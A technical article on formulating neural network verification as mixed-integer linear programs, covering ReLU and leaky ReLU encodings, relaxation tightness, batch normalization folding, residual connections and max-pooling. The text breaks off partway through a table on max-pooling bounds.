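# Encoding max-pooling, residual connections and disjunctive output specifications as mixed-integer programs

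## Neural network verification as a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which it fails. Much of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that a classifier mislabels after a change too slight for a person to see. Attack algorithms search for such inputs, usually by following the network's gradients, but an adversarial example may still exist when an attack fails to find one.

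One exact way to verify a network is to write it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers, here 0 or 1. General-purpose software can solve these programs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solving them has become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, through improvements in algorithms and hardware combined.

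### The verification question

A verification query has three parts: a network f with fixed weights, a bounded set C of allowed inputs, and a property P of the output. The goal is to prove that f(x) has property P for every x in C. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of verifiers that uses standard file formats, ONNX for the networks and VNNLIB for the specifications of C and P.

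*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the strategy that exact methods share. The verifier collects the constraints that a counterexample would have to satisfy: the input lies in C, each layer's output follows from its input, and the network's output violates P. Any solution to these constraints is a counterexample, and if the program is infeasible, the property is proved.

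For an image classifier, C is typically the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε, and P requires the correct class to have the highest score. Negating P gives a disjunction over the rival classes, which a later section covers. A simpler query considers only one rival class k. For this query, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) maximizes f(x)ₖ − f(x)ᵢ over the allowed inputs, where i is the correct class. Any allowed input that gives a positive value is an adversarial example, and a negative maximum proves that no allowed input makes class k outscore class i. The scores here are the raw outputs of the last linear layer. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but the verifier can leave it out because it does not change the ranking of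 the classes.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict and rejects only false properties. MILP verification is both, but in practice it always runs under a time limit, which leaves some queries undecided.

### The ReLU as four inequalities

The linear layers enter the program as equations. The activation functions are harder. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs y = max(x, 0), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Let l and u be bounds on x, that is, proven lower and upper limits over all allowed inputs, and suppose that l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the unit with one binary variable a:

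y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which excludes nothing because x is never below l. When a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which also excludes nothing. The two values of a therefore give the two pieces of the function. At x = 0, both values are allowed and give the same output.

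Constraints such as the third and fourth are big-M constraints. The binary variable turns each one off by loosening it with a constant large enough to make it redundant. Here the constants are u and −l.

The encoding is exact only if the bounds are valid. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence for one unit under that condition and extends it to a whole network, unit by unit. If a program uses l = −1 for a unit whose input can reach −2, then at x = −2 the constraints require y ≤ −1 when a = 0 and y ≤ −2 when a = 1, but y must be at least 0. The program therefore excludes an input that can occur, so its infeasibility would no longer prove that the property holds.

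A unit with l ≥ 0 always computes y = x, and a unit with u ≤ 0 always outputs 0, so neither needs a binary variable. Only an unstable unit, whose bounds allow both cases, needs one.

### What the relaxation allows

The fast methods of linear programming cannot handle binary variables directly, so a solver starts from the LP relaxation, the linear program obtained by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation allows every behaviour of the real network, as well as some that the network cannot produce.

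Consider a unit with l = −1 and u = 3. At x = 0 the true output is 0. The relaxation requires y ≤ 3a and y ≤ 1 − a, and at a = 1/4 both allow y = 0.75. In general, the best fractional value of a gives the upper limit

y ≤ u·(x − l) / (u − l)

which is the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) in this example. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x it bounds a triangle. Many verifiers work with this triangle and drop the variable a altogether; *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls it the Planet relaxation, after an earlier verifier.

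Looser bounds make the triangle larger. Some early encodings used a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, in place of both. When l = −1 and u = 3, M is 3 and the relaxation allows y = 1.5 at x = 0, twice the error under the original bounds. This error also loosens the bounds of later layers.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image with separate values of l and u, and 4,598 seconds with the single constant M. Most of that time, 4,465 seconds, went into computing bounds, while the time to solve the final program rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. These are old timings on modest hardware, but *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) still describes the tractability of the big-M encoding as depending on the bounds.

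The verifier first computes bounds on each unit's input. Interval arithmetic requires the least computation. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the verifier passes such ranges forward layer by layer. The ranges grow too wide because this method doesn't account for units in the same layer depending on the same inputs. A tighter method minimizes and maximizes each unit's input over the LP relaxation of the layers before it, which requires solving two linear programs per unit. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only where a better bound could still improve the encoding.

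### Branch and bound

When the relaxation does not decide the query, the solver uses branch and bound. It picks a binary variable, makes one subproblem with the value 0 and another with the value 1, and solves the relaxation of each. If a relaxation rules out a violation, the solver discards that subproblem. If the relaxation's solution sets every binary variable to 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver splits the subproblem again. With n unstable units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every instance.

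A small network from Bunel and colleagues shows the procedure at work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2. Two ReLU units compute y₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and y₂ = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is −y₁ − y₂. The property to prove is that the output always exceeds −5. (The true minimum is −4.)

Each ReLU receives an input between −4 and 4. Interval arithmetic bounds y₁ and y₂ between 0 and 4, so the output is at least −8, which is too weak to prove the property. The relaxation gives y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and y₂ ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 and the output is at least −4. One linear program therefore proves the property without branching.

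Now let the bounds on the two ReLU inputs be valid but loose, −8 and 8. The same query takes seven linear programs:

| Binary variables fixed | Lowest output in the relaxation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | −8 | split on a₁ |
| a₁ = 0 | −6 | split on a₂ |
| a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 | 0 | discard |
| a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 | −4 | discard |
| a₁ = 1 | −6 | split on a₂ |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 | −4 | discard |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | 0 | discard |

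Here the loose bounds forced the solver to try every combination.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the number of unstable units than on the network's size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs but different training. One had an average of 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The faster network also let the verifier exclude more rival classes in advance, so the unstable units may not account for the whole difference. The same team handled a residual network with 107,496 units, and attributes its success on big networks partly to the large share of stable units. However, Vidal and Ferry place the usual limit of MILP verification at a few thousand ReLUs, and *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) warns that with hundreds of unstable units the full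 program generally yields inaccurate bounds, even with the commercial solver Gurobi.

The top tools in recent competitions therefore combine branch and bound with fast propagation of linear bounds through the network, rather than relying on a general MILP solver alone. They still branch on the cases of each unit and depend on how tightly they relax it, so the choice of encoding matters for these tools too.

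### Sharp and ideal formulations

Comparing encodings requires a standard of tightness. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) take theirs from integer programming theory. They model the graph of a unit, which is the set of all pairs of an allowed input and its output.

- The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For the ReLU with bounds −1 and 3, the hull of the graph is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3).
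- A formulation is sharp if its LP relaxation, seen in the input and output variables only, equals the convex hull. The four inequalities above are sharp for a ReLU with a single input, since their relaxation is exactly that triangle.
- A formulation is hereditarily sharp if it stays sharp after the solver fixes any of the binary variables. For a maximum with three binary variables, setting one of them to 0 should leave the hull of the points that remain.
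- A formulation is ideal if every corner point of its LP relaxation has whole-number binary variables. The four inequalities for the single-input ReLU bound a tetrahedron in the variables (x, y, a), with corners (l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1), so they are ideal.

A sharp formulation need not be ideal, although every ideal formulation is sharp. For example, the ReLU with bounds −1 and 3 can be encoded with the loose constant M = 3 and the upper line of the triangle as an extra inequality. The relaxation is then the correct triangle in x and y, but it still has a corner at x = −1, y = 0, a = 2/3. If the solver returns this corner, it may branch on a even though y is already the correct output for x.

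The ReLU encoding is sharp when x is a single free quantity, but in a network x is a weighted sum of many inputs, and the encoding is then no longer sharp. Anderson and colleagues give the example max(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, 0) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the point (1, 0) the weighted sum is −0.5, so the true output is 0. The convex hull also allows only 0 there, because every real input and output of the unit satisfies y ≤ 0.5·x₂. The big-M relaxation, however, allows y = 0.25, with a = 1/2. The gap can grow without limit. For a sum of n inputs, with n even and each input between −γ and γ, there is a point where the hull allows only 0 and the big-M relaxation allows γn/2.

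Combining ideal formulations of individual units does not generally give an ideal formulation of the whole network, because the relaxation of the combined program can mix cases that no single input produces together.

### Which components need binary variables

The method covers any piecewise-linear component, meaning one whose input space divides into finitely many regions on each of which it is affine (linear plus a constant). The number of pieces determines how much computation the method requires.

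| Pieces | Components | Binary variables per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One | fully connected and convolutional layers, average-pooling, residual connections, batch normalization and dropout after training | none |
| Two | ReLU, leaky ReLU | one if unstable, otherwise none |
| More than two | max-pooling, maxout, argmax, hard tanh | several |

Max-pooling outputs the largest value in a group of inputs called the pooling window, and maxout outputs the largest value among a group of affine functions. Argmax returns the position of the largest value, which a classifier uses to choose a class. Hard tanh is the identity between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range. Sigmoid and ordinary tanh are curved, so they have no exact mixed-integer linear encoding.

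There is little dispute about how to encode components with one or two linear pieces, but researchers disagree about the best way to encode a choice among many alternatives, such as the inputs of a pooling window or rival classes. Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum directly, with one binary variable per input. Bunel and colleagues rewrite max-pooling as linear layers and ReLUs, so that a verifier built for ReLUs can handle it without modification. Anderson and colleagues add inequalities that bring the relaxation closer to the convex hull. For rival classes, one can also remove the choice from the program and solve a smaller program for each class. Bunel and colleagues cite as an advantage of their approach that a single procedure replaces these separate queries.

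A tighter formulation usually has more variables or constraints, so the solver visits fewer subproblems but spends longer on each. Theory alone therefore does not determine which of these options is best. Huchette and colleagues report that the classical ideal formulation of the ReLU, which needs an extra copy of the unit's inputs, often performs worse than expected in practice, even though its relaxation is the tightest possible for a single unit.

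## Batch normalization, residual connections and leaky ReLU

Once a network is trained, batch normalization and residual connections add only equations to the program, and a leaky ReLU needs at most one binary variable. These components still affect how long verification takes. Batch normalization can introduce very large and very small coefficients, and residual connections can loosen the bounds, which makes more ReLUs unstable.

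### Folding batch normalization into a linear layer

A batch normalization layer rescales each unit, or each channel of a convolutional layer, separately. During training it subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples, divides by the batch's standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The output for one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. After training, the layer uses a stored mean μ and variance σ² instead, and turns a value v into

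z = γ·(v − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the size of a perturbation. Everything except v is now fixed, so with s = γ/√(σ² + ε), the formula becomes the affine function z = s·(v − μ) + β. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this holds only at evaluation time, so the verifier must read the network in evaluation mode.

Usually v is the output of a linear layer, v = w·x + b. Substituting this into the formula gives

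z = s·(w·x + b − μ) + β = (s·w)·x + s·(b − μ) + β

A single linear layer with weight w' = s·w and constant b' = s·(b − μ) + β therefore computes the same function as the two layers. This substitution is called folding. For example, with s = 4, w = 3, b = 0.5, μ = 1 and β = 0.3, the folded layer has w' = 12 and b' = 4·(−0.5) + 0.3 = −1.7. At x = 1, the original layer outputs 3.5, which the normalization turns into 4·2.5 + 0.3 = 10.3. The folded layer also outputs 12 − 1.7 = 10.3. In a convolutional layer, the same s multiplies every weight of the filter that produces the channel.

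Folding removes one variable and one equation per unit, but it does not tighten the bounds. In the example, if x lies in [0, 1], then v lies in [0.5, 3.5], and the normalization maps this range to [−1.7, 10.3]. Interval arithmetic on the folded layer gives the same bounds. If γ is negative, the lower bound on v gives the upper bound on z, and vice versa.

The stored mean and variance can't replace computed bounds, because they summarize the training data and an adversarial input may push a value many standard deviations away from μ. A verifier that assumed that z lies within, for example, three standard deviations of its mean could exclude real inputs and certify a false property.

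### Where folding does not work

The verifier can fold batch normalization into the preceding layer only if that layer is linear, the normalization directly follows it, and no other part of the network uses its output. If a ReLU comes between them, the verifier can often fold the normalization forward into the next linear layer instead. If that next layer is a convolution with zero padding, a folded constant would be wrong along the image's border, because the network inserts the zeros after the normalization and the shift does not apply to them.

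Folding also fails in residual networks that send the sum v from one residual connection both to a normalization layer and to the next residual connection. The next connection needs the original v, so rescaling the layers that produce v would change the network. The program therefore keeps v as a variable and adds the equation z = s·(v − μ) + β. This equation needs no binary variable, and a solver can often eliminate it by substitution before the search starts.

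Unlike batch normalization, layer normalization, which transformers commonly use, computes its mean and variance from the current input even after training. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the input is not piecewise linear, so layer normalization cannot be encoded exactly in the same way. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of small vision transformers whose designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, among other simplifications, because transformers are hard to verify.

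### Large coefficients and rounding errors

A channel that varied little during training has a small σ² and therefore a large s. With γ = 1, σ² = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, s is about 95. A channel with γ close to 0 gets weights close to 0. The coefficients in one program can therefore differ by several orders of magnitude. This matters because solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic and accept small constraint violations.

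Suppose a solver treats any value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole, and a ReLU has the upper bound u = 1,000. The solver then accepts a = 10⁻⁵ as 0, but the constraint y ≤ u·a still allows y = 0.01 when the true output is 0. If a later normalization multiplies y by 95, the error grows to 0.95, which may be enough to change the predicted class. Running the network on the proposed input exposes a false counterexample of this kind. A false proof is harder to detect because it has no input to test.

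Rescaling can sometimes help. For any c > 0, max(c·x, 0) = c·max(x, 0), so dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and constant by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. In the folding example, c = 4 restores the weight of 3 and changes the constant to −0.425. It also multiplies the outgoing weights by 4, so rescaling is useful only if those weights are small enough to begin with.

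Tjeng and colleagues tested a more drastic change on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units, many of whose weights were close to 0. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to 0, then rescaled the rest. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, removing weights also makes the program smaller, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the coefficient range. The proofs also apply only to the altered network.

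Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Folding preserves the network's function in exact arithmetic, but the folded and original networks may round differently. The annual verification competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, since one tool might prove the original property while another found an input that violated only the loosened version. In 2026 the organizers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and recomputed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output met its constraints only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organizers did not use the result to penalize a tool that had reported a proof.

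### Residual connections and their bounds

A residual connection, also called a skip or shortcut connection, adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output:

v = x + F(x)

The program needs one such equation for each coordinate of v. The addition requires no binary variables, although the ReLUs inside F may. If x and F(x) have different sizes, the network usually passes x through a linear layer first, which only adds more equations.

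*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) defines a network so that each unit receives a weighted sum of all earlier units, including those several layers back. Residual connections therefore need no special case, since each one is a nonzero weight on a unit from an earlier layer.

Verification can still become harder because x and F(x) depend on the same input. Interval arithmetic adds their ranges as if they could vary independently. Consider a block that computes

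y = x − max(x, 0), with x between −1 and 1

When x is negative, y = x, and otherwise y = 0, so the true range of y is from −1 to 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately and subtracts the range of max(x, 0), which is 0 to 1, from the range of x, which is −1 to 1. This gives a range from −2 to 1. Neither limit can be reached, because −2 would require max(x, 0) = 1 when x = −1, and 1 would require max(x, 0) = 0 when x = 1.

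The LP relaxation keeps x linked to the variable r that stands for max(x, 0). It requires r ≥ x, so y = x − r is at most 0. It also requires r ≤ (x + 1)/2, so y is at least (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1. The relaxation therefore gives the exact range from −1 to 0.

Suppose another ReLU takes y as its input. If the bounds on y are −2 and 1, this ReLU is unstable and needs a binary variable. If they are −1 and 0, it always outputs 0 and needs none. The difference grows if the network repeats the block, feeding each copy's output into the next. After k blocks, interval arithmetic gives a range from −(k + 1) to 1 and treats the ReLU in every block as unstable. But only the first ReLU can switch, because every later block receives an input that is never positive. For four blocks, an encoding based on interval arithmetic therefore uses four binary variables, although one is enough.

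The relaxation is exact here because the block contains a single ReLU with a single input. Its relaxation is the convex hull of its graph, and a linear quantity such as x − r reaches its minimum and maximum over a convex hull at corners, which are real pairs of an input and its output. With several ReLUs this no longer holds. Adding max(−x, 0) to the block makes the output 0 for every x, but the relaxation still allows values up to 0.5 in either direction:

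| Output of the block, for x between −1 and 1 | True range | Interval arithmetic | LP relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − max(x, 0) | −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| x − max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) | 0 only | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The value 0.5 in the lower row comes from x = 0, where the relaxation allows the second ReLU to output 0.5 while the first outputs 0. A ReLU that takes this output as input would still need a binary variable.

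When Tjeng and colleagues tighten a ReLU's bounds with linear programs, they compute the upper bound first and skip the lower bound if the upper bound is at most 0. The ReLU after the block x − max(x, 0) would therefore need one extra linear program rather than two. They also describe keeping the binary variables of the earlier layers when computing a bound. Solving these mixed-integer programs to optimality gives the best possible bounds, which are 0 and 0 for the lower row of the table, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. The solver can still stop early, because the best limit it has proved so far is a valid bound.

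Linear bound propagation, the main method of the leading competition tools, can capture some of the same cancellation without a linear programming solver. It replaces each unstable ReLU with one straight line below it and one above it, then works backwards to express the output's bounds in terms of the input. In the first block, the upper bound on y = x − r depends on the line below r. The line r ≥ x gives y ≤ 0 because the direct path and the ReLU cancel, whereas r ≥ 0 gives only y ≤ x, and so an upper bound of 1. The choice of line therefore determines whether the next ReLU needs branching. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these choices step by step, using gradient ascent, to improve the bounds.

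A residual connection can also help state a property. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller whose allowed output depends on its input. The competition's file format could not express this relation directly, so the designers added a skip connection that copies the inputs into the output, followed by a linear layer. A MILP does not need this workaround because inputs and outputs are variables in the same program, and any linear constraint can relate them.

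### Encoding the leaky ReLU

An ordinary ReLU passes back no gradient for negative inputs during training, which can slow or stop learning. The leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative inputs by a constant α between 0 and 1, often a small one:

y = max(αx, x)

The encoding follows from that of the ordinary ReLU. If r = max(x, 0), then y = αx + (1 − α)·r, since this equals x when x is positive and αx when x is negative. Substituting the four ReLU inequalities for r gives

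y ≥ x,  y ≥ αx,  y ≤ x − (1 − α)·l·(1 − a),  y ≤ αx + (1 − α)·u·a,  a ∈ {0, 1}

for a unit with l < 0 < u. Anderson and colleagues give the same formulation. Checking the two values of a shows that it is exact:

- When a = 1, the upper limit containing l becomes y ≤ x, so y = x. The inequality y ≥ αx then requires x ≥ αx, which means x ≥ 0. The upper limit containing u becomes y ≤ αx + (1 − α)·u, which holds automatically for y = x because x never exceeds u.
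- When a = 0, the upper limit containing u becomes y ≤ αx, so y = αx. The inequality y ≥ x then requires αx ≥ x, which means x ≤ 0. The upper limit containing l becomes y ≤ x − (1 − α)·l, which holds automatically for y = αx because x is never below l.

At x = 0 both cases give y = 0. The argument depends on α being less than 1. In some networks the slope α is learned, and if it exceeds 1, the function becomes the smaller of x and αx, so the inequalities must change direction.

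A verifier that supports only ordinary ReLUs can also handle a leaky one by using the formula y = αx + (1 − α)·r, which combines a ReLU with a skip connection. Unlike in the earlier blocks, interval arithmetic gives the exact output range here, from αl to u, because both terms increase with x and reach their limits at the same inputs.

The LP relaxation of a leaky ReLU is the triangle with corners (l, αl), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is (1 − α)·(−l)·u/2, which is 1 − α times the area for an ordinary ReLU, because replacing the ordinary ReLU's output r with αx + (1 − α)·r multiplies every vertical distance by 1 − α. With l = −1, u = 3 and α = 0.1, the area falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the largest output in the relaxation at x = 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.675. With α = 0.01, the area shrinks by only 1%.

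Replacing ordinary ReLUs with leaky ones does not necessarily make a network easier to verify. An ordinary ReLU that is always inactive outputs 0, so the verifier can delete it, along with any earlier units that feed nothing else. A leaky ReLU that is always inactive outputs y = αx. It needs no binary variable, but its equation stays in the program, and variation in x still affects later layers. An unstable leaky ReLU also has a wider output range, from αl to u instead of 0 to u, which can loosen the bounds of later layers.

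### A tighter leaky ReLU

The leaky ReLU's encoding, like the ordinary ReLU's, stops being sharp when x is a weighted sum of several inputs. In the earlier example, x = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the true output at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is −0.05, but the relaxation allows y = 0.175 when a = 1/2. The error of 0.225 is 0.9 times the ordinary ReLU's error at the same point.

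Anderson and colleagues remove this error with additional inequalities that use the bounds on the individual inputs. Let the weighted sum be x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. For each input i, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the smallest and largest possible values of wᵢxᵢ. The verifier assigns each input to a set I or leaves it out, and obtains the upper limit

R = (sum over i in I of wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ·(1 − a)) + (b + sum over i not in I of qᵢ)·a

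for an ordinary ReLU. The corresponding inequality for the leaky ReLU is

y ≤ αx + (1 − α)·R

The inequality is valid because it allows the correct output for both values of a. When a = 1, R equals x plus the sum of qᵢ − wᵢxᵢ over the inputs outside I. These terms are never negative, so the right-hand side is at least x. When a = 0, R is the sum of wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ over the inputs in I, which is also never negative, so the right-hand side is at least αx.

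In the example, putting only x₂ in I gives R = x₂ − 0.5·a. At x₂ = 0, the inequality becomes y ≤ −0.05 − 0.45·a. Since y ≥ αx requires y ≥ −0.05, a must be 0 and y must be −0.05, which is the true output.

Adding these inequalities for every possible set I makes the formulation ideal, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant. However, a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such sets, so the solver starts with the four basic inequalities and adds others only when its current solution violates them. The verifier can find the most violated inequality in time linear in n because it can decide independently whether to put each input in I. It includes input i if wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ·(1 − a) is smaller than qᵢ·a at the current solution. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a = 1/2, this rule selects the set containing only x₂.

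Anderson and colleagues measured the benefit of the added inequalities on ordinary ReLUs, using 100 queries on a small digit classifier with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The average time fell from 1,233 seconds with the basic encoding and the solver's own settings to 174 seconds with the added inequalities. They did not test leaky ReLUs, so it is unclear whether the gain would be similar.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette extend the approach to activation functions with more pieces. They begin with staircase functions, in which every piece is either flat or has the same fixed slope. Hard tanh is one, but the leaky ReLU is not, because its slopes are α and 1. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette then use the method for staircase functions to build one for general piecewise-linear functions. For a leaky ReLU, the simpler rule of Anderson and colleagues is enough.

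### Verification of residual networks

The large residual network verified by Tjeng and colleagues classifies images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. The table compares it with a smaller convolutional network for the same dataset. The perturbation size is the largest allowed change to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation.

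| | Convolutional network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| ReLUs | 6,244 | 107,496 |
| Average number of unstable ReLUs | 371 | 1,906 |
| Average number of subproblems | 196 | 41 |
| Average time per image | 22.4 s | 15.2 s |
| Test error without perturbation | 39.14% | 72.93% |
| Adversarial error | 49.84% to 50.20% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

On the residual network, the MILP verifier reached the 1,200-second time limit for only 0.31% of the images, and these images account for the gap between the lower and upper bounds on adversarial error. The best earlier bounds were 76.52%, from a gradient-based attack, and 78.52%, from an incomplete verifier, so the MILP verifier reduced the share of undecided images from 2% to 0.31%.

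Much of this success comes from how the networks were trained. Both were trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the loss under perturbation, and the residual network was trained for the same perturbation size that the verifier later checked. On average, the verifier proved that 96,122 of the residual network's ReLUs were always active and another 9,468 always inactive. This left fewer than 2% unstable, so the network was close to linear around each image. The verifier also ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine rival classes before the main search.

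The network was less accurate as a result, misclassifying 73% of the test images even without a perturbation. Each of these images is already a counterexample, which may help explain why the median number of subproblems was 0. The verifier's performance is better judged on the 27.07% of test images that the network classified correctly. It proved robustness for about 83% of these and left about 1% undecided. The result does not show that a MILP solver could verify an ordinarily trained residual network of the same size, in which far more of the ReLUs are likely to be unstable.

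The residual network had five times as many unstable units as the convolutional network but needed fewer subproblems and less time, so the time does not depend only on the number of unstable units.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, report that the competition had no residual category in 2020, one residual benchmark in 2021 and two in 2022. Over the same period, the leading tools moved from CPUs to GPUs. In 2022 the top three tools all used GPUs and branch and bound, and the top two added further constraints to tighten their relaxations.

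The 2025 competition included residual networks with batch normalization for two harder image datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. According to Kaulen and colleagues, these networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Five of the seven ranked tools entered both benchmarks, including the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Parameters are a network's weights and constants, so these counts are not directly comparable with the 107,496 ReLUs in the older experiment.

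α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and entered every benchmark. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' description, which states that the tool supports residual connections through linear bound propagation and uses a mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks. The overall ranking does not reveal what share of the residual queries a tool solved. The organizers give the best tool on each benchmark a score of 100 whether or not it solved every query, and then add the scores across benchmarks.

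Some competition networks combine these components with others that are harder to encode. A 2025 benchmark from Collins Aerospace used a network with 1.8 million parameters that combined residual connections, leaky ReLUs, max-pooling and a squaring operation. Max-pooling has several exact MILP encodings, but a MILP can only approximate squaring because it is not piecewise linear.

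## Max-pooling with one binary variable per input

The most direct encoding of a max-pooling unit gives each input in the pooling window a selector, a binary variable that equals 1 if the unit takes its output from that input. The encoding uses only bounds that the verifier has to compute anyway. It adds no intermediate values between the window and its output, unlike an encoding that computes the maximum through a series of pairwise comparisons. Once the solver sets one selector to 1, the window becomes linear because the output equals one known input. The verifier can leave out inputs that are never the largest, and if only one input remains, the unit needs no binary variables. The encoding's main drawback is its loose LP relaxation.

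### The constraints and why they are exact

Let y = max(x₁, …, xₖ), and let lᵢ and uᵢ be bounds on xᵢ. Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum with

y ≥ xᵢ,  y ≤ xᵢ + Mᵢ·(1 − aᵢ),  aᵢ ∈ {0, 1}  for every i,

a₁ + … + aₖ = 1

The constant Mᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs, minus lᵢ.

Proving that the encoding is exact requires showing that every solution gives the correct output and that the constraints exclude no window that can occur.

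In any solution, the selectors sum to 1, so exactly one of them, aₛ, equals 1. The big-M constraint for this input becomes y ≤ xₛ, which together with the constraint y ≥ xₛ gives y = xₛ. The remaining constraints y ≥ xᵢ then make xₛ at least as large as every other input, so y is the maximum.

Now take any window whose values respect the bounds. Choose an input xₛ with the largest value, set y = xₛ and aₛ = 1, and set every other selector to 0. The constraints y ≥ xᵢ all hold, and so does y ≤ xₛ. For any other input i, the program requires y ≤ xᵢ + Mᵢ. Because s differs from i, the upper bound uₛ is among those that determine Mᵢ, so Mᵢ is at least uₛ − lᵢ. This gives

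xᵢ + Mᵢ ≥ lᵢ + (uₛ − lᵢ) = uₛ ≥ xₛ = y

and the constraint holds.

The argument still holds when several inputs share the largest value. Any of them can serve as xₛ, and y is the same in each case. However, a tie allows several combinations of binary values to represent the same network behaviour, so the solver may examine that behaviour more than once.

### Two choices of constant

Bunel and colleagues use a slightly different constant, obtained by subtracting lᵢ from the largest upper bound among all the inputs. Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024) give the same constant in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program*. It is also valid, because it is never smaller than the constant of Tjeng and colleagues, and a larger constant only loosens the constraint.

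Leaving xᵢ out of the comparison changes the largest upper bound only if xᵢ alone has it. So the two constants differ for at most one input in each window, by the gap between the largest and second-largest upper bounds.

This gap can still matter, for example in a ReLU. Anderson and colleagues derive their ReLU formulation by treating the unit as a maximum with two inputs, x and the constant 0. With bounds l and u on x, and both bounds on the constant equal to 0, the rule of Tjeng and colleagues gives −l for x and u for 0, which produces exactly the four ReLU inequalities. The rule of Bunel and colleagues gives u − l for x. With l = −1 and u = 3, that is 4 rather than 1, and at x = 0 the relaxation allows y = 1.71 rather than 0.75. Bunel and colleagues encode ReLUs separately, so their own programs do not have this problem, but a verifier that includes 0 among the inputs of a max-pooling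 unit should use the smaller constant from Tjeng and colleagues.

If the verifier uses only the bounds, the constant of Tjeng and colleagues is the smallest valid one for any input xᵢ that another input can exceed, because xᵢ could equal its lower bound lᵢ while another input equals the largest of the other inputs' upper bounds. Smaller constants can be valid if the verifier also uses the fact that the inputs of a window depend on the same earlier values.

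### Dropping inputs that are never the largest

An input whose upper bound does not exceed another input's lower bound can never be the only largest input, so the verifier can drop it along with its selector. Consider a 2×2 window with these bounds:

| Input | Bounds | Mᵢ by the rule of Tjeng and colleagues | Mᵢ by the rule of Bunel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
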